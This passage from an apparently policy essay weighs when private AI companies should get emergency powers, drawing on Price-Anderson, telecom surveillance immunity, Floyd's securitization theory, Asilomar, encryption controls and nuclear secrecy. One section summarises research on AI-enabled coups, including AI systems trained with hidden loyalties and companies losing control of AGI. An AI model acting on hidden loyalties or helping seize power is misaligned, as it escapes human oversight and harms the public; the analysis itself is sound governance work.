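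Supporters can therefore say that the act has cost taxpayers little. Critics reply that the industry has avoided paying for the protection it would need against a much worse accident. Both may be right, because a guarantee can be valuable to a company even if it is never used, just as fire insurance is valuable to someone whose house never burns down. The limit may also weaken a company's incentive to prevent the worst accidents, although the NRC licenses reactors and owners still stand to lose the plant itself. Because owners share the bill, each has a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants.

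The Supreme Court upheld the limit in 1978, and Congress has extended the act five times. Some extensions improved the bargain for the public. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with payments from the industry, and in 1988 it raised the total to about $7 billion. But in 2024 it extended the act by 40 years, to the end of 2065. The campaign group Beyond Nuclear complains in *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act* (2024) that both chambers did this without a hearing. Even the American Nuclear Society had asked only for extensions of at least 20 years.

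The act also favors some reactors that nobody has built yet. A plant with six small reactors of 120 megawatts each would count as one reactor, so after an accident elsewhere its owner would owe at most $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million. This may help a new industry get started, as the original act did. But the nuclear industry first received protection because it had no record to show insurers, and by 2024 it had operated for more than 60 years.

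### Immunity for telephone companies

After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect certain communications without the court orders that a 1978 law required, and telephone companies helped. *The New York Times* revealed part of the program in December 2005, and customers sued AT&T the next month. Their main witness, a retired technician named Mark Klein, described equipment in a San Francisco building that copied internet traffic and sent it to a secret room.

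Customers filed about 40 such lawsuits against telephone companies. Federal law set minimum damages of $1,000 per person for some of the alleged violations, so a class of 20 million customers could have claimed $20 billion.

The companies, which had not started the program, joined the Bush administration in asking Congress to end the lawsuits. In October 2007 the Senate intelligence committee recommended doing so. Its members had read the government's letters telling the companies that the president had authorized the surveillance and the attorney general had found it lawful. In one letter, which covered less than 60 days, the legal finding came from the White House counsel instead. The committee concluded that the companies had acted in good faith and worried that, without protection, firms might refuse to help in a future emergency. It also thought the lawsuits were unfair to the companies,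 because the government's secrecy claims kept them from using the letters in their defense.

Opponents answered that the law already protected companies that helped with surveillance if they had a court order or a written certification from the attorney general that no order was needed. Large telephone companies had lawyers who knew these rules. The companies could refuse to help, at least in some cases. Qwest, one of the largest, reportedly refused to hand over its customers' call records because the NSA had no court order.

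Congress also considered narrower solutions. In March 2008 the House passed a bill that would have let judges hear the companies' defense in secret. Some senators wanted to make the government the defendant in place of the companies. Either plan would have addressed the unfairness that concerned the Senate committee and still let a court decide whether the surveillance was legal.

The law that passed in July 2008 ended the lawsuits instead. The attorney general could certify to a court that a company had helped with a program the president authorized after September 11 and had received written assurance that the program was lawful. The judge could examine the classified evidence in private but had to dismiss the case if substantial evidence supported the certification, whether or not the program had been lawful. The immunity covered help given between September 11, 2001, and January 17, 2007.

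A federal judge dismissed the main group of lawsuits in 2009. An appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year. People could still sue the government under the law, but the leading case against the NSA ended in 2022 without a ruling on whether the surveillance had been legal. The immunity protected the defendants whom customers had the best chance of holding responsible.

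The same law required the inspectors general of several agencies to review the surveillance program. In 2009 they reported that most of the intelligence officials they interviewed had trouble naming specific cases in which the program had directly contributed to a counterterrorism success. They also described serious disagreement inside the Justice Department over whether parts of the program were legal. Congress had already voted on immunity, so the review came too late to inform that vote.

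### Comparing the safeguards

These four selected cases can suggest which conditions matter, but not how often exemptions go wrong. They are well known partly because people sued, Congress investigated or critics kept complaining. An exemption that worked without controversy and then expired would have attracted less attention. All four cases are also American, and the results might differ in countries with weaker courts or stronger regulators.

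The table compares four features of each case. It treats AT&T's two attempts to use national security separately, because they had different results.

| Case | Time limit | Outside review | Obligations in return | Access to evidence for the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry codes, 1933–35 | Two years | A short-lived review board, then the Supreme Court | Rules on wages, hours and bargaining | Anyone could see the unemployment |
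| AT&T settlement, 1956 | None | A brief court hearing; Congress investigated afterwards | Patent licenses and a ban on entering new businesses | Officials repeated AT&T's account |
| AT&T's plea to avoid a breakup, 1981–82 | None proposed | A judge, with public comments on the settlement | The breakup itself | The judge examined the Defense Department's sources |
| Price-Anderson Act, since 1957 | Ten years at first; now runs to 2065 | Congress at each renewal, courts and a regulator | Insurance, shared payments and fewer legal defenses | Published studies, with little early experience to test them |
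| Telephone immunity, 2008 | Permanent, but only for help given in 2001–07 | Judges could not use these cases to decide whether the program was lawful | None | Some legislators and judges saw classified material |

Time limits helped when Congress used them to reconsider the terms, as in the early Price-Anderson renewals, which moved much of the cost from taxpayers to the industry. A 40-year extension delays the next scheduled review for more than a generation. Beneficiaries can also ask for more time when a limit expires, and the president wanted to renew the industry codes even though they had the shortest limit.

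The two AT&T cases give the best evidence for outside review, because AT&T and the Defense Department made much the same argument both times. In 1956 a judge accepted the settlement after a few minutes, and the public learned only later who had written the defense secretary's letter. In 1981 Greene found out who had supplied the Defense Department's evidence before he decided how much to trust it. But the cases also differed in other ways. Baxter was determined to continue the case, while Brownell had been eager to end it. AT&T also had more to gain from a compromise in 1982, because computers had become a large business.

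These cases show that requiring something from companies in return is not enough. Patent licensing spread the benefits of AT&T's research but left the company's hold on the equipment market in place. If Cole and Ohanian are right, the high wages that Congress required from colluding industries helped prolong the Depression. The shared payments under Price-Anderson fit their purpose better because they provide money for people harmed by an accident. The telephone companies gave nothing new in return for immunity, though arguably they had already done what the government asked.

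The dangers were mostly undisputed. Millions of people were out of work in 1933, the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, reactors could melt down, and terrorists had just killed nearly 3,000 people. Outsiders had much more trouble finding out whether the privileges were necessary. They could count the unemployed but could not easily tell whether fixing the price of steel would help them. They knew that the military used telephones, but the telephone company supplied most of the technical case against its own breakup. In the surveillance case, customers could not even see the letters that supposedly justified the companies' conduct.

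## When would a real threat justify giving private firms special powers?

Even if everyone agreed that AGI was dangerous, it would be hard to tell whether companies needed special powers, as it was with the earlier threats. If independent scientists established that AGI could well kill everyone within ten years, legislators would still have to decide whether to give any company an antitrust waiver, permission to work in secret or protection from lawsuits, and on what terms.

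### Floyd's theory of just securitization

Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, has developed the fullest account of when emergency measures are morally right. In a 2011 article, she set three conditions: the threat must exist, what it threatens must deserve protection, and the response must suit the threat. In *The Morality of Security* (2019), she developed these into a theory modeled on just war theory, which sets moral limits on when and how states may fight. Floyd compares emergency measures to war because both can override basic rights and leaders can use both to advance "dubious political agendas".

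She defines securitization more narrowly than the Copenhagen School does. For her, it must include measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily reject because of the harm they do or risk. Five conditions must hold before anyone may resort to such measures, as Floyd explains in her *Symposium introduction* (2022):

1. There is an objective existential threat. This means a danger that, "with a sufficiently high probability", threatens the survival or essential character of people, a political or social order, an ecosystem or another species.
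2. The referent object deserves protection. People always do, but a state or other social order does only if it meets its members' basic needs and respects those of outsiders.
3. Whoever declares the threat sincerely intends to protect the referent object they named.
4. The expected good outweighs the expected harm, and "the only relevant good" is protection from the threat.
5. The measures have a better chance of providing that protection than less harmful alternatives.

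Under the fourth condition, a company that asks for a waiver to prevent human extinction can't count new medicines, American jobs or a lead over China among the benefits. Protecting humanity easily satisfies the second condition, but protecting the company's market position would not.

Floyd also sets conditions for how people carry out the measures. The measures should target only the threat, be effective, do as little harm as possible, and respect certain human rights. Once the threat has gone, the people using them must stop, ideally with a public announcement, and try to repair relations so that the emergency does not return. If the measures were unjust from the start, they must end at once. Floyd thinks it possible that no real securitization has ever met her standard.

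### When the company that warns also gains

Just war theorists usually require that whoever starts a war has the authority to do so. Floyd omits this condition so that her theory can cover groups other than states. She thinks her conditions on sincerity and on the referent object already rule out "agent-benefiting" securitization. *The morality of security* (Floyd, Loader and colleagues, 2022), a symposium on her book, defines agent-benefiting securitization as one that mainly benefits the actor who declared the threat.

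That leaves a gap when the actor is a company. Suppose a waiver slightly reduces the chance of extinction and saves each AI company $10 billion a year. The executives may sincerely want to protect humanity, and humanity may well gain more than they do. The waiver could then meet Floyd's conditions even if the companies wrote it themselves. Sincerity is also the hardest condition for outsiders to check.

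AI companies also differ from most people who warn of a threat because they help to cause it. In *States, last resort and the obligation to securitize* (2019), Floyd separates intended threats from those that are side effects of what people do. These side effects include "harmful neglect", when people fail to guard against harm they could foresee. A company that builds AGI without adequate safeguards, while believing it might kill people, would fit that description.

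Those who cause a threat have a duty to address it. In *States and the Obligation to Securitize*, a chapter of her 2024 book *The Duty to Secure*, Floyd imagines a rich state that dumps toxic waste in a poor one, causing cancer and famine there. The rich state must deal with the problem, though it may try ordinary measures before extraordinary ones. Nothing in the example suggests that it is entitled to extra power over the people it poisoned. Similarly, a company that cites the danger of its own product should start with precautions that need no exemption, such as slowing its work.

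A real threat would justify giving a private firm special powers if the danger were independently proven, someone other than the firm made the decision, the people affected gave a mandate for it, and those people could take the powers back.

Independent proof means that someone who gains nothing from the measure confirms both that the danger is real and that the measure would reduce it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilization and from a permanent loss of human control over the future. They argue that each step toward any of these outcomes needs its own evidence. A test showing that a model can break into servers supports a warning about hacking, but it does not show that people would fail to stop the model afterwards or that nobody would survive.

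The company can propose a measure, but another body should decide whether there is an emergency, what the terms are and when the emergency is over. The Roman Republic had a version of this rule. A consul, usually at the Senate's request, named a dictator for no more than six months, so the dictator did not declare the emergency that brought them to power. For AI, the rule would stop a company from choosing the evaluators who certify the danger. It is hard to find enough experts who have never worked for these companies and don't hope to, so a government would probably have to train and pay its own.

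Floyd would resist requiring a mandate. She rejects the idea that an audience must approve a securitization, and in her 2024 book she gives little weight to the consent of the people being protected. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014–15, some West Africans denied that the disease was a threat and attacked the foreigners who came to contain it. She thinks it was better to save people than to respect their refusal, especially since children were among those at risk.

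This is a good argument for a medical team that treats patients and then leaves. But a company with a special exemption stays and may become more powerful every year, so the people who must live with that power have a stronger claim to decide whether to grant it. Their consent need not be unanimous, and a vote by an elected legislature after public hearings would be a reasonable mandate. An American legislature, however, could not represent the rest of humanity. Floyd herself accepts that consent would matter more in a theory of long-term security management.

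If the army and the hospitals all run on one company's AI, officials may not dare to cancel its privileges, even if the law lets them. So besides setting an expiry date for those privileges, the government needs a second supplier or the ability to run the systems itself. Privileges that legislators never describe as temporary need the same safeguards. Fiona de Londras, a law professor, points out in the symposium that international counterterrorism rules adopted since 2001 were meant to be permanent and so fit poorly into a theory of emergencies, and Floyd concedes the point.

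In her chapter on states, Floyd would let a state hire private military and security companies only if it could not otherwise fulfill an overriding duty or deal with a threat it caused itself. She is wary of these companies partly because relying on them may make wars more frequent. A government that wants to give an AI company special powers should likewise have to show that no public body could do the job.

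The criminologist Ian Loader objects that emergencies leave little time for this kind of moral reasoning. Floyd replies that even in the COVID-19 pandemic, two weeks passed between the British prime minister telling people with symptoms to stay at home and the lockdown becoming law. Amodei's warning in September 2026 concerned the next six to twelve months, long enough for a legislature to vote. If the danger were only days away, officials could allow a measure that would lapse after a few weeks unless legislators confirmed it.

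### A temporary agreement to slow down

The four leading American AI companies might ask for an antitrust waiver so they can agree to stop training models above a certain amount of compute for twelve months. If independent experts had confirmed the danger, the main uncertainty would be whether a pause would reduce it more than the alternatives.

Whether a one-year pause would reduce the danger depends largely on who else is developing AI. If open Chinese models are four months behind, as Doctorow says, their developers could catch up in four months and spend the other eight pulling ahead. The pause might then only move the danger to other companies. A shorter pause, or an agreement that included Chinese developers, would have a better chance of reducing it. The companies that paused would also need to show what they could learn in the extra time, because a year in which nobody solved any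 safety problem would only delay the danger.

The companies' intentions are easier to test here than in most cases. Since a pause would save them money, the government could require them to spend all the savings on safety research chosen by a public body. If a company still wanted the pause, that would be good evidence that it was sincere, though it might also hope to protect its market position.

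The waiver should cover only training above the limit. The companies could not discuss prices, salaries or customers, and any newcomer that reached the limit could join on the same terms. Public inspectors would check how much compute each company used. The waiver would expire after twelve months, and renewing it would require a new vote and new evidence.

With these terms, the agreement could be justified. But a law setting the same limit for every developer would usually be better, because it would also bind companies that refused to sign and would not require competitors to negotiate with one another. The waiver is easiest to justify as a stopgap, when the danger is likely to arrive before legislators can pass such a law.

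### A secret project to beat a worse rival

Suppose a company learns that a dictator's engineers are eighteen months from AGI. It decides to build AGI first and tells nobody, because publicity would make the dictator hurry. If its information is correct and its motives are good, this is the strongest form of the "safe hands" argument.

Floyd's original conditions might allow the project, because the threat is real, the people in danger deserve protection, the company is sincere, and secrecy may offer the best chance of success. But the project fails all four further requirements: no outsider has checked the evidence, the company has judged its own case, nobody has voted for the project, and outsiders can't stop a project they don't know about.

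Even a company with accurate information today could be wrong in six months, and a secret team has few people to tell it that the race is over. The company might also lose control of its own AGI. If the project succeeded, the company would have to announce that it owned the most powerful technology in the world and then give up exclusive control of it, and nobody could force it to.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a further danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People seizing power have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and coups have failed when enough refused. AI that could do the work of those soldiers and officials would remove this check. The researchers are most worried about AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group having sole access to AI abilities useful in a coup, such as hacking or military planning.

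A secret AGI project is designed to give one group sole access to the system, and its secrecy makes hidden loyalties easier to build in. A single executive or engineer could train the system to obey them without telling their colleagues, so the company's general good character would offer little protection. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing the most powerful abilities among several independent parties. Outsiders could not enforce these measures on a project they didn't know existed. Sharing makes theft more likely, so the number of parties should probably be small.

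The company could instead tell its own government in confidence, which would be less dangerous. Public inspectors could then check the intelligence and the AGI without the dictator finding out. In *Non-state Actors and the Obligation to Securitize* (2024), Floyd argues that groups within a state may securitize only when the state fails in its duty to provide security.

A weak AI policy probably would not count as such a failure. When Floyd discusses intervention by foreign states, she says America's poor efforts against gun violence still count as addressing it, because people have a right to a response but not to one that always works. The company would have a better case if its government had collapsed or was helping the dictator. Floyd allows groups to resist a state that threatens its own people. Even then, the company should divide control of its AGI among people who could stop one another,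 because nobody else could.

### Do high stakes settle the question?

Some people would reply that extinction is so terrible that even a small reduction in its probability is worth almost any loss of freedom. To test this argument with invented numbers, suppose that giving a company special powers cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 4%, but raises the chance of entrenched private rule from 1% to 3%. The first risk falls by one percentage point and the second rises by two, so on these figures alone, the measure reduces expected harm only if the catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as entrenched private rule.

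Many people would say that extinction is far more than twice as bad, since people under bad rulers can still have lives worth living and may one day regain their freedom. But entrenched rule might never end. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count a "stable unremovable totalitarian regime" as an existential risk alongside extinction, because either would permanently deprive humanity of its full potential. Anyone who gives extinction enormous weight because it would destroy the long-term future must give such a regime great weight too. Permanent private rule might be worse than a catastrophe from which civilization could recover.

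The probabilities are also uncertain, but this doesn't change the calculation if the uncertainty is the same in both directions. If the measure is equally likely to cut the risk by half a point or by one and a half, the average is still one point. But the estimate may come from a company that wants the power, and so be too optimistic. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the measure does nothing about the catastrophe. The expected reduction falls to half a point, and the catastrophe must now be more than four times as bad.

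The measure is easier to justify if it can be cancelled. Suppose inspectors would soon discover if it was not working, and cancelling it would limit the rise in the risk of private rule to 0.2 points. The average rise would then be 1.1 points instead of 2, and the catastrophe would have to be only 2.2 times as bad as private rule to justify the measure.

The case for giving a company special powers is weaker if an alternative would concentrate less power. Suppose the company could cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 4% but would raise the chance of private rule from 1% to 3%. Suppose a public regulator could cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.2% and would raise the chance of private rule to only 1.2%. Choosing the company over the regulator would then reduce the chance of catastrophe by a further 0.2 percentage points and add 1.8 points to the chance of private rule.

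| Comparison | Reduction in chance of catastrophe (points) | Increase in chance of private rule (points) | How bad the catastrophe must be, relative to private rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special powers or no action | 1 | 2 | More than 2 times |
| The same, with a 50% chance of doing nothing | 0.5 | 2 | More than 4 times |
| The same, if officials can cancel a failure early | 0.5 | 1.1 | More than 2.2 times |
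| Public regulator or no action | 0.8 | 0.2 | More than 0.25 times |
| Special powers or public regulator | 0.2 | 1.8 | More than 9 times |

Someone who thinks the catastrophe would be five times as bad as private rule should prefer special powers to doing nothing, but the regulator to both. Comparing a measure only with doing nothing can make it look necessary when it isn't. Floyd's fifth condition guards against this mistake by requiring a comparison with less harmful alternatives.

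The figures leave out ordinary harms, such as slower medical progress, and are calculated as if the two dangers were separate. But a company that nobody could remove might become careless and cause the catastrophe it had promised to prevent.

### Strong control or resilience?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known case for strong control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Some people would have wanted to use it, and no existing police force could have caught them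 all.

Bostrom argues that a world facing a technology that would by default destroy civilization might survive only with extremely effective policing, strong global governance or both. He imagines a surveillance system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. He does not recommend building it now, and he warns that such powers could produce tyranny. But he thinks people who reject them in all circumstances should consider what they would do if such a technology were invented.

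If AGI let any small group make a weapon that could kill millions, Bostrom's argument would justify severe limits on who could use AGI, but not leaving those limits to a company. His concern is that some people with dangerous technology will have bad motives or make mistakes, and that includes people who work for AI companies. A company could help enforce the limits, as banks help enforce the law by reporting suspicious payments, but it would need at least as much supervision as its customers.

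The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and oppose restricting powerful models to a few developers. They argue that the knowledge needed to build these models is widespread and the cost of building them keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become ever more intrusive. Restriction would also concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one could cause failures everywhere at once.

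Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email often cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can check the sender and block suspicious links, even if the message was written by a person or a foreign model. These arguments remain fairly persuasive even if AI advances far faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

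The main disagreement is about whether society can recover from the first serious failure. If it can, resilience is attractive, because each failure shows people what to repair. Bostrom's argument is stronger when a single failure could be final, because nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. As in the dispute over open models, the case for restriction is stronger in biology than in software, so a government could reasonably restrict a few biological capabilities and leave most other uses of AI open. Neither position supports giving a private company exclusive, unsupervised control.

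### Wæver's preference for ordinary politics

Wæver prefers to avoid emergency measures where possible. He thinks every securitization does some harm, including "the empowerment of a smaller elite". When someone calls an issue a matter of security, he wants others to ask why, and what would follow from treating it that way.

Floyd replies in the 2019 article that this preference is "impractical in the face of real threats". Most people who call for emergency measures believe the threat is real, and the Copenhagen School has no way of showing them when they are wrong. This criticism is fair because a government facing a deadly epidemic needs to know more than the dangers of emergency powers. But Wæver's concern matters more when the smaller elite is unelected and owns the dangerous technology.

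Floyd also gives ordinary politics an important place in her account of when there is a duty to securitize. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, another chapter of the 2024 book, she argues that the duty arises only after people have tried plausible, less harmful measures at least once without success. Trying these measures gives better evidence than predicting their effects, and may solve part of the problem. She makes an exception for cases where it is already clear that they would fail. For example, a government with missiles flying towards it does not have to try diplomacy first.

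As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI safety law, so it could not know how well one would work. By Floyd's reasoning, legislators could grant an antitrust waiver if they judged it the best available option and it met her other conditions. But no company could rightly claim that legislators had a duty to grant one unless the evidence against ordinary regulation was already overwhelming.

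## How have earlier security issues been returned to ordinary politics?

Floyd argues that people must give up emergency measures once the threat has gone. But those who hold emergency powers often help decide whether it has gone, and they may have reasons to keep those powers. Desecuritization means returning an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary political debate and law. Americans have at least partly desecuritized genetic engineering, encryption and nuclear energy. They sometimes did this carefully, but in other cases officials just kept quiet about a danger that remained.

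### Theories of desecuritization

Wæver developed the idea while studying Cold War Europe. Open challenges gave communist governments there an excuse for repression. Western supporters of détente, the easing of tension between the two blocs, therefore tried to turn supposed threats to the state into ordinary disagreements about trade, travel and human rights. Wæver summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!"

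To desecuritize an issue, people have to start treating it as an ordinary matter, such as one for budgets, courts or safety inspectors. Announcing that it is no longer a threat isn't enough, because the announcement still uses the language of security, as Hansen (2011) explains in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*.

Opposing security measures may not be enough to return an issue to ordinary politics. *Freedom and security in the EU* (Huysmans, 2006), from a book on European migration policy, discusses campaigners who opposed tough security measures by defending civil liberties. Huysmans thinks they stayed inside the security frame because they accepted that policy is a trade-off between freedom and security and only asked for a different balance. To leave the frame, they would have had to connect freedom to something else, such as equality or justice. Similarly, someone who answers a warning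 about AGI by defending the freedom to innovate has accepted that the choice is between freedom and safety. Who should pay when an AI agent damages a company's computers is a different kind of question, and courts have long experience with similar ones.

Huysmans also doubts that handing an issue to experts will stop it from being treated as a security threat. Some people hoped officials working out of public view would give migrants more rights. But police and border specialists were already influential in those closed discussions, and had done much to link migration with crime and terrorism. Ending the public debate would have left the issue to them.

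Huysmans criticized Wæver's preference for desecuritization, or moving issues out of security, as technical and managerial. Hansen replies that this preference was political from the start, because Wæver wanted to give East European dissidents room to change their societies. She sorts desecuritization into four forms.

| Form | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilization | The conflict continues, but both sides stop treating every dispute as a threat to survival | Cold War détente |
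| Replacement | One threat leaves the security agenda while another joins it | Turkey came to see Syria and Iran as less threatening, but northern Iraq as more so |
| Rearticulation | People find a political solution to the grievances behind the threat | A 1920 referendum and later minority policies settled the Danish-German border conflict |
| Silencing | The issue disappears from discussion, although people may still be in danger | After Sierra Leone's civil war, aid programs treated female soldiers as victims or camp followers, so they missed out on help that male soldiers received |

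Silencing an issue can end an emergency without removing the danger. After the Second World War, Yugoslavia's communist government suppressed discussion of massacres by Serbian and Croatian forces. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, politicians revived these memories to present the other group as a threat. Hansen doubts that old hatreds had simply been frozen for forty years, but thinks the silence gave those politicians useful material. The effect is more direct with a technical danger. If a government stops collecting reports of reactor faults, the public will hear about fewer of them even though the reactors are no safer.

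### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumors in hamsters. In June 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

Two years later, biologists had an enzyme that made it much easier to splice DNA from almost any source. They asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and it put Berg in charge. In July 1974 Berg's committee called on scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiments. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would splice in DNA from animal viruses. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over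 the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, this was the first time scientists in any discipline had voluntarily stopped experiments in a new field.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how closely the organizers controlled the meeting. Paul Berg chose the final guest list, and the sixteen journalists who attended had to promise not to publish anything until it ended.

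The scientists agreed to resume most experiments with physical containment in secure laboratories and biological containment through weakened organisms that could not survive outside them. Experiments that seemed more dangerous would need stricter safeguards, and some would still have to wait. Only four or five people voted against the final statement. One was James Watson, a discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the 1974 call for a pause but now wanted to end it without such detailed restrictions.

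Critics complained that scientists were making public policy in private. Science for the People, an activist group, sent the meeting an open letter in which biologists doubted that their colleagues were capable of "wisely regulating this development alone". They wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. Participants never formally discussed the letter. That evening, lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and government regulators. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement.

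The scientists at Asilomar were therefore protecting their power to regulate themselves, even though they used it to restrain their own work. Some also had money at stake. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes a tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. One of the technique's inventors, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

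The day after the meeting ended, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. Fredrickson, who became the agency's director that year, turned it into detailed guidelines and issued them in 1976 after a public review. The NIH was also the main funder of the research, so it was regulating work it wanted to succeed. The guidelines did not bind companies without federal money, though many followed them. Congress considered several bills to cover everyone but passed none.

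The public had more influence in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments. In the summer of 1976 Mayor Alfred Vellucci held televised hearings, and the city council asked researchers to suspend this work. The council then appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and a physician. After months of testimony from scientists on both sides, the board recommended letting the research go ahead with more safeguards than the NIH required, such as a city committee to oversee it. The council made these recommendations law in February 1977 and applied them to companies as well as universities.

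The residents showed that people outside the field could understand the evidence and reach a moderate decision. The law didn't drive the industry away. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened a laboratory in Cambridge a few years later, and many other companies followed.

Meanwhile, the evidence was becoming more reassuring. Most experiments used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories since the 1920s. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. Even so, Fredrickson says the NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978. It then moved most experiments to lower levels of containment over several years. The government also brought people with a wider range of backgrounds onto the advisory committee.

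The rules made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory to work on the human insulin gene because the experiment required the strictest containment. But nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA research. The biosafety protocols from Asilomar are still in force in the United States, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*.

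The relaxation has critics. Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) treats the risk assessment as political as well as technical, and connects it with the defeat of legislation in Congress. Evidence about K-12 also had little bearing on other organisms or on people who meant to cause harm. The rules reduced the risk of accidents, but the Asilomar organizers had left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to the meeting, was then setting up a secret program that would use genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous.

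### Cryptography

Until the 1970s the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, had little competition in advanced cryptography. Then university researchers began to publish new ways of making codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap.

The next year, an NSA employee warned an engineers' association that publishing such work might violate arms export laws. The agency said he had acted on his own. Hellman presented the research anyway, with support from Stanford's lawyers. In 1978 the government ordered a professor in Wisconsin, George Davida, to keep his encryption device secret, but lifted the order after protests. The NSA then settled for a voluntary arrangement in which researchers could submit papers before publication and the agency could request changes but not demand them.

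The government had more success restricting exports, because it classed encryption products as munitions. It limited the length of the key, the secret number needed to unlock a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that could try every 56-bit key in about nine days. At that speed, it could try every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

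The government relaxed the limit in stages.

| Date | What companies could export without a full case-by-case review |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Products with 40-bit keys |
| End of 1996 | 56-bit keys, if the company promised to develop a way for officials to recover them |
| End of 1998 | 56-bit keys without that promise, and longer ones for banks and some other customers |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, after a single government review, but not to embargoed countries |

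In 1993 the Clinton administration tried to keep government access to encrypted communications by proposing the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while two government agencies held copies of the keys. Few people bought the chip, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use its encryption without leaving the government a usable key.

Critics of US encryption policy had often been told that they would change their minds if they saw the secret evidence. Congress therefore asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the question. Thirteen of the sixteen members of the council's committee received security clearances and classified briefings. In the committee's 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, those thirteen concluded that the public could debate the policy reasonably without the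 classified material. The full committee found that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and recommended loosening export controls gradually without abolishing them.

That was a useful way to handle secret evidence because people outside the NSA could tell the public whether it changed the argument, even though the committee didn't publish what it had seen. The government still took more than three years to go as far as the 2000 rules, under pressure from software companies, foreign competition and free speech lawsuits.

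The 1990s export restrictions on encryption did lasting damage to security. In 2015 researchers found that about a third of encrypted websites still accepted weak keys designed to comply with them. An attacker could trick some browsers into using these keys and then read the traffic. The government had intended the restrictions to keep foreigners' messages readable, but they left Americans exposed long after it dropped them.

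Police had feared that strong encryption would shut them out. This happened later and less often than they predicted, at least with wiretaps. American courts began collecting figures on encrypted wiretaps in 2001, and no jurisdiction reported that encryption had kept police from reading messages until 2012, when it happened in four cases. Locked phones became a bigger problem, but the FBI exaggerated it. The bureau said it could not open nearly 7,800 phones in a single year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many more than once. *The Washington Post* reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

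Outsiders can't easily judge how much foreign intelligence the NSA lost, because the agency keeps that evidence secret. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the agency was spending about $250 million a year on a program that included secretly influencing commercial products to make them easier to break into. The security professionals had continued the dispute out of public view, much as Huysmans would have expected.

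### Nuclear energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear technology under the strictest secrecy rules the United States had ever applied in peacetime. All information about making atomic weapons, producing nuclear fuel or using it for power was secret unless the government decided otherwise, even if a private scientist had discovered it. Disclosing it with intent to harm the country could carry the death penalty. The law also made the government the sole owner of nuclear fuel and created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), to run the nuclear program.

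The secrecy covered experiments on human beings as well as weapons. In a 1947 memo, an AEC official told staff to classify documents about the experiments if releasing them might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The public did not see the memo until the 1990s.

In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under license and gave them access to much of the secret nuclear information. By then the government wanted a civilian nuclear industry, which it later helped by limiting liability. But Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote the industry and to keep it safe, so commissioners who refused a license for safety reasons would be slowing the industry they were supposed to build.

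The conflict appeared almost at once. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The AEC's own expert panel reported that there was not enough evidence the reactor would be safe there. The commissioners withheld the report from the public and let construction begin. Labor unions challenged the decision all the way to the Supreme Court and lost. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, though little radiation escaped.

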